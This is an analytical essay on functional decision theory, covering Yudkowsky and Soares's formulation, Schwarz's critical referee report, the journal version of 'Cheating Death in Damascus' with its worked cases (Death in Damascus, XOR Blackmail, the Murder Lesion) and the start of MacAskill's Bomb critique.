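To turn this into a formula, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it. Then do(X = a) means: set X to a, update everything that the arrows from X lead to, and leave the rest alone. The two theories are:

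- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is expected utility, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. Under CDT she changes a variable that stands for her physical act, whereas under FDT she changes one that stands for the FDT algorithm's output given P, G and x. The formula for FDT therefore contains FDT itself, but this is harmless because an agent can have a variable for the output without yet knowing its value.

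The paper's two graphs for Newcomb's problem have the same shape. In the graph for Carl, who follows CDT, a node for his predisposition has one arrow to his act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. In the graph for Fiona, who follows FDT, the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition. When Carl sets his act to "one box", the probability that the box is full does not change, because no arrow leads from his act to the prediction. When Fiona sets the output of her function, the change reaches both her act and the prediction.

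| | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable changed | The act | The function's output |
| Chance the box is full, if "one box" | p | 0.99 |
| Chance the box is full, if "both boxes" | p | 0.01 |
| Expected value of one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Expected value of both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

Fiona's totals match an evidential decision theorist's, but the two choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. Fiona smokes, because in her graph for that problem the output of her function has an arrow to smoking and none to cancer.

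By the time she decides, Fiona is nearly sure that she will take one box and that it is full. She still doesn't take both, because to imagine doing so she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and then the prediction changes too. This doesn't require her to believe that any signal travels back in time, but she does have to suppose that a function returns something it cannot return. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

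Observations don't make Fiona discard possibilities. They change which node she sets. In transparent Newcomb, on seeing that both boxes are full, she sets the output of her function for the input "full". If that output is "one box", the predictor has probably filled the large box. If it is "both boxes", he has probably left it empty, and she faces an empty box instead. Assuming that she would take both boxes on finding the large one empty, the totals are:

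- One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as Dai's theory does, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### The argument from utility

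Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of CDT and EDT would both commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full. But Yudkowsky and Soares think these points matter only because utility matters. A good predictor treats followers of FDT better, so they get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causal decision theorist should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her.

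Anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as one in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 only to people who always choose the act that comes first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2008. They report failing to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

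They have no formal definition of fairness, though, and they describe one obstacle to finding one. A game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona. Its rules would refer only to acts, but Fiona would always lose and Carl could win.

Their last case is blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start an unstoppable program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she does so only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so they pay, which makes them worth blackmailing. Fiona refuses to pay, even after she receives the blackmail letter.

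Fiona may refuse even if the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose that the blackmailer blackmails everyone who would pay, and also 0.09% of the people who would refuse, because he wrongly expects them to pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Fiona therefore refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%, which is the $1,000 demand divided by the $1,000,000 damage.

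### What happened at the journal

In 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that he had refereed the paper for a journal he didn't name. It had already been through one round of revisions there. Schwarz recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected the paper, which he found understandable because it still had serious problems. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining ground among philosophers.

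Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but he didn't count that against publication, since arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. He expected a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and argue coherently for its main claims. He thought the FDT paper met only the first of these standards. He denied that the authors' status as outsiders had decided the matter, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

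### Refusing to pay a dollar

In Schwarz's version of the blackmail case, the demand is only $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment will keep it secret. You are certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone already being blackmailed. He originally called cooperating with one's twin insane too, but later withdrew the word for that case, which he considers tricky. He also admitted that the blackmail case isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

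A commenter called artifax replied in January 2019 that the situation cannot arise if the blackmailer never errs, because she would then never blackmail a follower of FDT. A story in which such a follower refuses and is ruined is therefore contradictory, as is one in which a follower of CDT finds a million in a transparent box. If predictors sometimes err, artifax added, such situations are possible but uncommon, and FDT still does better on average. Schwarz answered that all his predictors were fallible, so nothing in his cases was impossible, which is enough to meet the charge of contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares could not have relied on that charge, because they explicitly say that Fiona should refuse a blackmailer who has misjudged her.

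Another commenter, James, objected to Schwarz in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the paper's arithmetic, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but said he needed only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. His example still works, though it needs a far better predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem.

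A LessWrong user, dxu, tried to explain why the past might matter to someone already facing the demand. dxu suggested that "you" in the story might be only a hypothetical person whose behavior the blackmailer is considering, and that your decision determines whether you are that person or the real one. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it is relevant to rational choice.

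### Procreation

In the blackmail case, Fiona at least considers how her own character affects the way others treat her. Schwarz devised another case, Procreation, to show that FDT considers more than this. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well have had none, so under FDT she should have a child. An agent who followed CDT in her position would not have a child and would have a much better life.

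Artifax and James both thought Schwarz's story incoherent. If the father faced the same choice, then so did his father, and so on without end. If he didn't, we can learn nothing about his choice from the agent's. Schwarz replied that he had written only that the agent has *reason to believe* her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT both handle this without paradox. He offered to change his mind if someone showed him a proper application of FDT to the case, but no one in the thread did. However, if the agent's belief about her father is false, the problem isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which requires accurate beliefs.

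Someone else objected in 2022 that the comparison is lopsided because the follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. One defender of FDT made the comparison more equal by giving each agent a father who followed the same theory as the agent. Most followers of CDT are then never born, while followers of FDT are born and miserable. But this version raises the same dispute as blackmail did, because among people who exist to make the choice, those who follow CDT are still happier.

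The blogger omnizoid pressed this point in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, using a case in which people who would cut off their own legs are more likely to exist. Omnizoid argued that once you exist, you have no reason to care how probable your existence was. Heighn, defending FDT, accepted that its followers would cut off their legs, arguing that a decision procedure makes its decision more than once, including once in the prediction.

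### Two ways of keeping score

The paper's main argument was that FDT's followers do better, and Schwarz doubted that this was even true. Take 10,000 followers of each theory, and the blackmailer who errs about 0.09% of those who would refuse:

| | Number blackmailed | Loss to each of them | Average loss over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| CDT | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

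Anyone who compares the last column will prefer FDT. Schwarz thinks it is somewhat more adequate to compare how well agents do once they face a given problem, regardless of how they came to face it. By that standard, CDT's followers do a thousand times better. He grants that he can't prove his test is the right one, and that the other test makes sense for an engineer choosing which rule to build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime.

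Even an engineer would need to know what world the agent will live in. Schwarz illustrates this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge itself, but people who would one-box in the ordinary problem get $1,000 and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

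Yudkowsky and Soares had ruled out almost exactly this case by classing as unfair any problem that punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz's report had already challenged their definition of fairness. He argued that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, he added, EDT will often beat FDT. He could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT. His objection seems right as far as the paper goes, because Yudkowsky and Soares need a definition of fairness that someone could accept before choosing a theory, and they admit that they don't have one.

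A commenter on Schwarz's later post offered an argument that an engineer could act on without defining "fair". The commenter said that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and that this often resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems might well be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other.

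### A causal agent with other desires

That answer draws on an alternative Schwarz had proposed in 2018. To build an agent who resists blackmail and cooperates with its twin, one can change what the agent wants and leave its decision theory alone. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each clone minds the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so a follower of CDT stays silent.

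Blackmail needs a different adjustment. Blackmailers will leave someone alone if he is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with the blackmailer than pay. Schwarz said that for a world like ours, he would build a successful agent by making it follow CDT and care about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought that problem almost never comes up.

James objected that this removes the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. He compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on software, and argued that a decision theory should pass all of them, however contrived. Changing the agent's goals to get a pass defeats the purpose, he said, and would mean giving up on ever building a provably correct AI. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards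 FDT fails every test in the post. Schwarz's proposal is a good explanation of why evolution didn't make people follow something like FDT. It is less useful to someone who wants to build an agent with one particular goal, and it requires affection in one case and spite in another.

In 2022, a comment under the same post made Schwarz less confident that Newcomb problems hardly ever occur. The commenter, D, described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide by majority vote. Schwarz adapted the case to three human pilots who reason from the same data. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something has gone wrong with one of them and that the craft should divert. Three pilots who follow CDT therefore all seem bound to vote for diverting on every ordinary trip. EDT recommends carrying on, which is the sensible answer. Schwarz called this perplexing,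 conceded that such a case is relatively easy to set up, and later wrote a separate post about it, *The three pilots problem for CDT*. D did not intend the case to support FDT, and suspected that pilots who followed FDT would crash the plane.

### Complaints about the paper

The extracts from the report published in *On Functional Decision Theory* begin with an objection to the paper's use of "if". Suppose you are looking at an empty box in transparent Newcomb. In the ordinary English sense of "if", you would get nothing if you took only that box. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if you would get a million. If they mean this literally, FDT is just CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper understood it, combined with surprising claims about what would happen.

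That reading also fails in the blackmail case. Fiona refuses because refusing goes with never receiving a demand, but someone who never receives a demand never refuses one. FDT thus evaluates an act by considering situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. Schwarz advised the authors to write only about what would happen if FDT's output were "refuse", not about what would happen if the agent refused. The formula in the public version of the paper is written this way, but the surrounding prose still switches between the two. In that version, the authors compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which suggests that they weren't trying to describe English conditionals.

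Schwarz also made a more technical complaint, about a representation theorem that the causal decision theorist James Joyce proved in his 1999 book. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. Joyce's version covers both CDT and EDT, which differ only in how the agent supposes that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that it also covers FDT, as another way of supposing. Schwarz replied that FDT violates the first two conditions in the theorem's statement. First, FDT can require the agent to suppose something impossible, which arguably leaves her with incoherent probabilities. Second, supposing an act should make it certain that she performs it, but if she supposes that FDT recommends refusing a demand, she probably never receives one to refuse. Applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts would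 avoid the second problem but not the first.

Schwarz also found the paper's attacks on CDT and EDT largely "unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The paper criticizes EDT for its handling of medical cases such as the smoking lesion, though Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be very unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree in the public version, where they call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

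They also claim that a follower of EDT who is certain she will do something must do it, since she can't calculate the value of an alternative with probability zero. Schwarz noted that many people have rejected the premise that such values are undefined, and he saw no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. The public version of the paper includes a case that doesn't rely on zero probabilities. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she takes the $1.

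The paper alleges that CDT's followers imagine something impossible, namely their act changing while their decision function stays the same. "Who says that?" Schwarz asked. When he imagines taking one box, he also imagines his decision function returning "one box". He thought the charge implausible even against Pearl's version of CDT, the only one the paper discusses, and certainly false of Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions.

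The remaining complaint was that the paper mentioned neither Fisher's disposition-based theory nor Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, both of which FDT closely resembles. The public version lists Gauthier, Meacham, Spohn, Drescher and Dai in one sentence as having explored similar ideas. It omits Fisher, and its only citation of Gauthier is to the 1994 article in which he abandoned the position most like FDT. By the test in that article, someone who has already received a blackmail demand should apparently pay, because carrying out a policy of refusal would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it.

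Of Schwarz's complaints, MIRI's side conceded this one. A MIRI researcher who took questions from the public in November 2019 guessed that Schwarz was entirely right about the missing literature. Another defender of MIRI's approach agreed that the paper explains its relation to earlier work poorly, and attributed this to its authors knowing AI better than philosophy. The paper had already acknowledged that FDT lacks an account of impossible suppositions and a definition of fairness. MIRI's side did not concede his points about blackmail or the argument from utility. The MIRI researcher found Schwarz's criticisms unpersuasive and thought that he had missed some of the reasons for wanting a theory like FDT. Schwarz told James in 2022 that "the hubris with which it is usually defended" was also holding FDT back in academic philosophy.

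## "Cheating Death in Damascus": the version a philosophy journal accepted

The year after Schwarz published his report, a second paper on FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), passed peer review. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and added that the journal had once come second in a vote on quality. The paper offers FDT as the answer to two sets of counterexamples, one to CDT and one to EDT. Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois who specializes in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief.

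### From the workshop to the journal

The paper had been public for three years by then. MIRI released the first version in March 2017 with a blog post, *New paper* (2017), and two months later the authors presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. The 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) lists Soares first, while the journal version lists Levinstein first.

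The journal's referee reports are unpublished, so its reasons for accepting the paper can only be inferred. The most likely reason is the paper's choice of cases. Soares and Levinstein say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, and they look for problems where readers will mostly agree. They leave out the hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb and the blackmailer whom Fiona refuses to pay even when refusing ruins her.

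Soares and Levinstein also argue with causal decision theorists in the terms those theorists use. Schwarz had complained that the other paper discussed only Pearl's version of CDT. "Cheating Death in Damascus" starts from dependency hypotheses, as Lewis and Joyce do, and uses Pearl's graphs mainly for exposition. It spends several pages on recent work by Joyce, Frank Arntzenius and Arif Ahmed.

Finally, "Cheating Death in Damascus" asks readers to accept less than UDT does. MIRI described FDT as an umbrella term that carries fewer philosophical commitments than UDT and is easier to explain. MIRI also said its researchers held views about updatelessness that were further from the mainstream. The paper mentions those views only in one footnote, which refers readers to Dai's post.

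The 2017 text and an anonymized draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* prepared for the journal both name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as forerunners, so that list can't be why the journal accepted the paper. Of Gauthier's work, both texts cite only the 1994 article, and both omit Fisher. Schwarz could therefore have repeated much of his complaint about missing literature.

| | 2017 workshop text | Later text |
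|---|---|---|
| Abstract, on EDT and CDT | "both face fatal counterexamples" | "both face counterexamples" (2020) |
| Abstract, last sentence | A full FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity | Gone (2020) |
| How Death predicts | By running a copy of the agent's procedure | By any method whose result depends on her procedure (journal draft) |
| FDT's answer to XOR Blackmail | Argued in words | Argued in words and sums (journal draft) |

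Changing "fatal counterexamples" to "counterexamples" makes the abstract more modest, but cutting its last sentence removes an admission. In the body of the journal draft, the authors still call EDT "fatally flawed" and CDT's dependency hypotheses "hopelessly impoverished", and they still concede that nobody has a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

### Running from Death

Death in Damascus comes from Gibbard and Harper. In Soares and Levinstein's variant, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies; otherwise she lives, which she values at $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor. He chose his destination yesterday by predicting hers, and he can't change it.

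| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose that she begins 90% confident that she will stay. She is then also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Her choice can't move him, so under CDT she uses that figure for both options:

- Stay: 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- Flee: 0.9 × $999 + 0.1 × (−$1) = $899

Fleeing looks much better. But once she decides to flee, she becomes sure that Death is in Aleppo, and then staying looks better. She can't settle on either act without gaining a reason to do the other.

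Joyce and Arntzenius both dealt with this instability by adapting a model of deliberation from a 1990 book by Skyrms. In Joyce's version, her first calculation is itself evidence. She regards herself as rational, so on finding that fleeing scores higher she becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She recalculates with the new probabilities and repeats the process until recalculating no longer changes anything. That happens when the two options are equally good. If p is her confidence that she will stay, then:

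- $1,000 × (1 − p) = $999 × p − $1 × (1 − p), so p = 0.5005

At this equilibrium each option has an expected utility of $499.50, although she knows that she will die whichever she picks.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either act. Arntzenius holds that CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, which Soares and Levinstein find unattractive in a theory meant to guide action. They have her decide by tossing a mental coin weighted to match her confidence, and Death can foresee how it will land. She stays 50.05% of the time and flees 49.95% of the time, always dies, and wastes a dollar whenever she flees. Followers of EDT and FDT stay in Damascus and keep the dollar.

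The paper's model doesn't quite support MIRI's claim that a follower of CDT will "happily give up arbitrary amounts of utility" running from Death. If her life is worth $1,000 to her and fleeing costs c dollars, she flees with probability (1,000 − c)/2,000. She wastes at most $125 on average, when fleeing costs $500, and she never pays more than her life is worth to her. Her loss can grow without limit only if the value of her life does too.

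### A coin that Death can't predict

A causal decision theorist could dismiss a wasted dollar as a minor loss. In "Dicing With Death" (2014), Ahmed, a defender of EDT, made the case harder to dismiss by adding a way to survive. In Soares and Levinstein's version, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell the woman a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. She will certainly die if she doesn't buy it, but has an even chance of living if she buys it and lets it choose her city.

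Under CDT, staying is worth $1,000 times the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $1,000 times the probability that he is in Damascus. The two values add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is always $500 or more. The coin is worth only 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so she never buys it. Schwarz, who set out Ahmed's challenge in a blog post called *Dicing with death*, illustrated the reasoning with someone completely undecided. She is 50% confident that she would survive if she stayed and 50% confident that she would survive if she fled, so the coin would not improve her chances.

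A follower of EDT also values the coin at $499 and disagrees with a follower of CDT only about the alternatives. Choosing either city is conclusive evidence that Death is there, so both are worth nothing to her. She would pay almost $500 for the coin, while an undecided follower of CDT would pay nothing.

Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would turn the coin down, and they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. A causal decision theorist might instead use the argument from Schwarz's textbook about a friend who can see what the predictor did. A friend who knew where Death was would tell the woman to go to the other city, and would never tell her to buy a coin. This argument is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where the agent knows in advance that the friend would signal "both". The woman knows only that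 her friend would name one of the two cities, and she can't follow his advice without knowing which. People often have good reason to choose a safe option that they know isn't the best one available.

### Climbing Olympus

Death on Olympus removes the way out that a revised CDT might have with the coin. The woman can now stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. As before, Death has predicted where she will be, and surviving is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After subtracting the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

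| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on the mountain. Climbing is causally dominated, so any standard version of CDT forbids it, whatever that version says about equilibria or coin flips. Soares and Levinstein mention one possible exception, Spohn's unorthodox theory. Carl, who follows CDT, goes to one of the cities, dies and gets nothing. Fiona, who follows FDT, climbs the mountain and gets $500. So does a follower of EDT, though Soares and Levinstein think she climbs for the wrong reason, because she treats Death's destination as just another thing correlated with her act.

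The abstract presents this as a new kind of counterexample, but anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem already thinks that the best act can be causally dominated. A two-boxer can answer as Joyce's Rachel did, envying the climbers their meeting with the gods but denying that climbing brought Death to the mountain. The new part is the hope that readers will find the verdict obvious. Soares and Levinstein want readers to conclude from Olympus that logical dependencies matter to decisions, and then apply that conclusion to Newcomb's problem. A reader who sees that the two problems share a structure can just as consistently start with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and reject the verdict about Olympus.

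FDT recommends climbing only if Death's prediction depends on Fiona's decision function. In the 2017 text, Death runs a copy of her procedure. In the journal draft, he may instead consult an appointment book that lists where she will be. If Fiona thinks the book is reliable, she will also think its entry depends on what her function returns.

The draft gives an example of a reliable prediction that doesn't depend on Fiona's function. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that Fiona has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye color. Fiona takes both boxes, because no output of her function would have changed his prediction. The example is sound, but it doesn't separate FDT from EDT. A follower of EDT who knows her own eye color can already work out the prediction, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and she takes both boxes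 too. "Cheating Death in Damascus" acknowledges that a general account of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm is still needed.

### Termites

The paper's case against EDT is XOR Blackmail, which the 2017 text credits to Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper. ("XOR" is programmers' shorthand for "one or the other but not both".) A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He also predicts what she would do if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

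- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she won't pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. Paying would be good news, since it would mean that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000. Refusing would mean that she has lost $1,000,000. She therefore pays under EDT. Under CDT she refuses, because her choice doesn't affect whether she has termites, and refusing saves $1,000 either way. She also refuses under FDT, because a different output of her decision function would change whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites.

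Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and take 10,000 homeowners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Houses with termites | Letters sent | Loss to each recipient | Average loss over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 | 9,900 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | 100 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Being a payer costs $990 more on average and protects no one from termites. The sums in the journal draft would put the payer's average loss at $11,000, because they include the $1,000 payment even in cases where she gets no letter. This error doesn't affect the verdict.

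A follower of EDT still pays when the predictor is imperfect. If he is right 99% of the time, both about homeowners who would pay and about those who would refuse, someone who gets the letter and refuses has an even chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. Someone who gets it and pays has an expected loss of about $1,100.

### The tickle defense

Soares and Levinstein chose termites partly to avoid the tickle defense, which Eells developed in the 1980s. The defense relies on the agent noticing her craving before she decides whether to smoke.

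Schwarz's values for the smoking lesion show how this works. Suppose that an agent who feels the craving has a 0.8 probability of cancer whether or not she smokes:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Abstain: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

EDT now recommends smoking. The critic can restore the original problem only by supposing that the agent doesn't know what she wants.

Soares and Levinstein say that XOR Blackmail doesn't require this ignorance, so the defense doesn't work there. The letter, rather than a hidden craving, connects the homeowner's payment with the termites, and it does so even if she knows all her desires. MIRI's announcement also said that the changes that let a follower of EDT smoke won't stop her from paying the blackmailer.

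Whether the case is fully immune to the tickle defense depends on how the predictor works. In the journal draft, a diagram shows a predisposition that influences both the homeowner's act and the predictor's decision to send the letter. If she could observe that predisposition directly, she could already infer from the letter whether she has termites. Paying would then give her no further evidence, so EDT would recommend refusing. This is the version of the tickle defense that makes followers of EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein could reply that her predisposition to pay is the result of her current deliberation, so she can't know it until she has finished. That reply seems right for someone who is really undecided, but less so for someone who knows from long experience how she treats such letters.

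An evidentialist can also accept EDT's verdict and pay. Among people who receive the letter, payers are $999,000 better off than refusers, so she can use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against refusing. When Schwarz criticized FDT, he preferred to compare agents who already face a problem, and EDT wins by that test here. A causal decision theorist will answer that the refusers had termites before the letter came, just as two-boxers answer in Newcomb's problem that the box was already empty when they chose.

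A third reply keeps EDT's concern with correlation but gives up updating. Before any letter arrives, a follower of EDT would bind herself to refuse, since her policy is no evidence about termites and refusing saves $990 on average. She changes her mind only because she updates on receiving the letter. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends sticking to the earlier choice and refusing. XOR Blackmail counts heavily against ordinary EDT, but an evidentialist can avoid paying by becoming updateless, without accepting anything about decision functions.

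### Two cases from the other side

Soares and Levinstein also discuss two problems that philosophers had already used to test CDT. In Andy Egan's 2007 problem, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die. A follower of CDT who deliberates in Joyce's way ends up nearly certain that she won't press it.

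Fiona never presses the button. "Cheating Death in Damascus" treats psychopathy as a disposition to do certain things, so if her function returned "press", she would be a psychopath. The paper notes that someone might instead see psychopathy as a condition that bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her acts directly. FDT would then handle the button like the paper's last case, where it recommends the risky act.

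The last case is Joyce's Murder Lesion. You are aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to your country, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

Before you consider what your own inclination reveals, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the more you lean toward shooting, the worse shooting looks. Under Joyce's CDT, you reach equilibrium when you are 25% confident that you have the lesion. Soares and Levinstein say that you then shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation is, but that figure holds only when the correlation is almost perfect. With Joyce's percentages, you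 shoot about 32% of the time.

FDT seems at first to give the same answer, but Soares and Levinstein argue that it recommends shooting. A lesion can't change what a fixed mathematical function returns, they say, so it must influence people in some other way. They suppose that with probability y an agent's wiring makes her shoot or hold fire regardless of what FDT recommends, and that FDT controls her act otherwise. Only a fifth of the agents whom FDT controls have the lesion, so shooting adds 2 × (1 − y) on average. They accept that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, because many shooters were wired to shoot.

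This defense of FDT is coherent, but it doesn't compare FDT and CDT under the same assumptions. Soares and Levinstein fault CDT's followers for sometimes shooting when a shot is strong evidence of the lesion. They then defend FDT by describing a situation in which a *deliberate* shot is no evidence of the lesion. A follower of CDT who knew she was in that situation would also expect to gain 2 by shooting, and would have no reason to hesitate.

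### What became of the cases, and of their author

Later philosophers made more use of Ahmed's coin example than of the termite example. Preston Greene and Dmitri Gallow took up the coin example at about the same time as Soares and Levinstein, and most of this early work accepted that it refutes CDT. Anyone who rejects that conclusion can question whether Death's powers make sense, or whether letting a coin decide is an option on a par with the others.

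The best-known critics of FDT have mostly written about the paper that a journal rejected, rather than the one that passed peer review. Will MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, read a revised version of Soares and Levinstein's paper before posting *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019, but he chose to criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. omnizoid returned to the subject in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), relying on MacAskill and on Schwarz's report.

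It didn't mean that a philosopher had adopted the theory, either. The University of Illinois' undated profile *Ben Levinstein* calls Levinstein a proponent of FDT "on some days". Omnizoid at first counted him as the theory's only adherent among academic decision theorists, then corrected the post and put the number at zero. Levinstein says he never believed FDT but thought it was a fun view. When he wrote the paper with Soares, he gave most of his credence to CDT. He now gives most of it to EDT, which his paper says the termite case refutes. He credits Ahmed with persuading him, but has recently argued against EDT as well.

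## The Bomb case and the replies to it

MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested it as a quick way to understand why LessWrong writers and academic philosophers disagree. He said he was not much of a decision theorist and apologized that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper. The two sides still disagreed about its first case, Bomb, in 2026.

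### Burning to death to save $100

In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

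Those last details remove the ordinary reasons for sticking to a principle. She has no reputation to protect, nobody to deter, and no later problem in which a good habit could help her. Under CDT and EDT she takes Right. According to MacAskill, under FDT she takes Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, so she would face no bomb and save $100.

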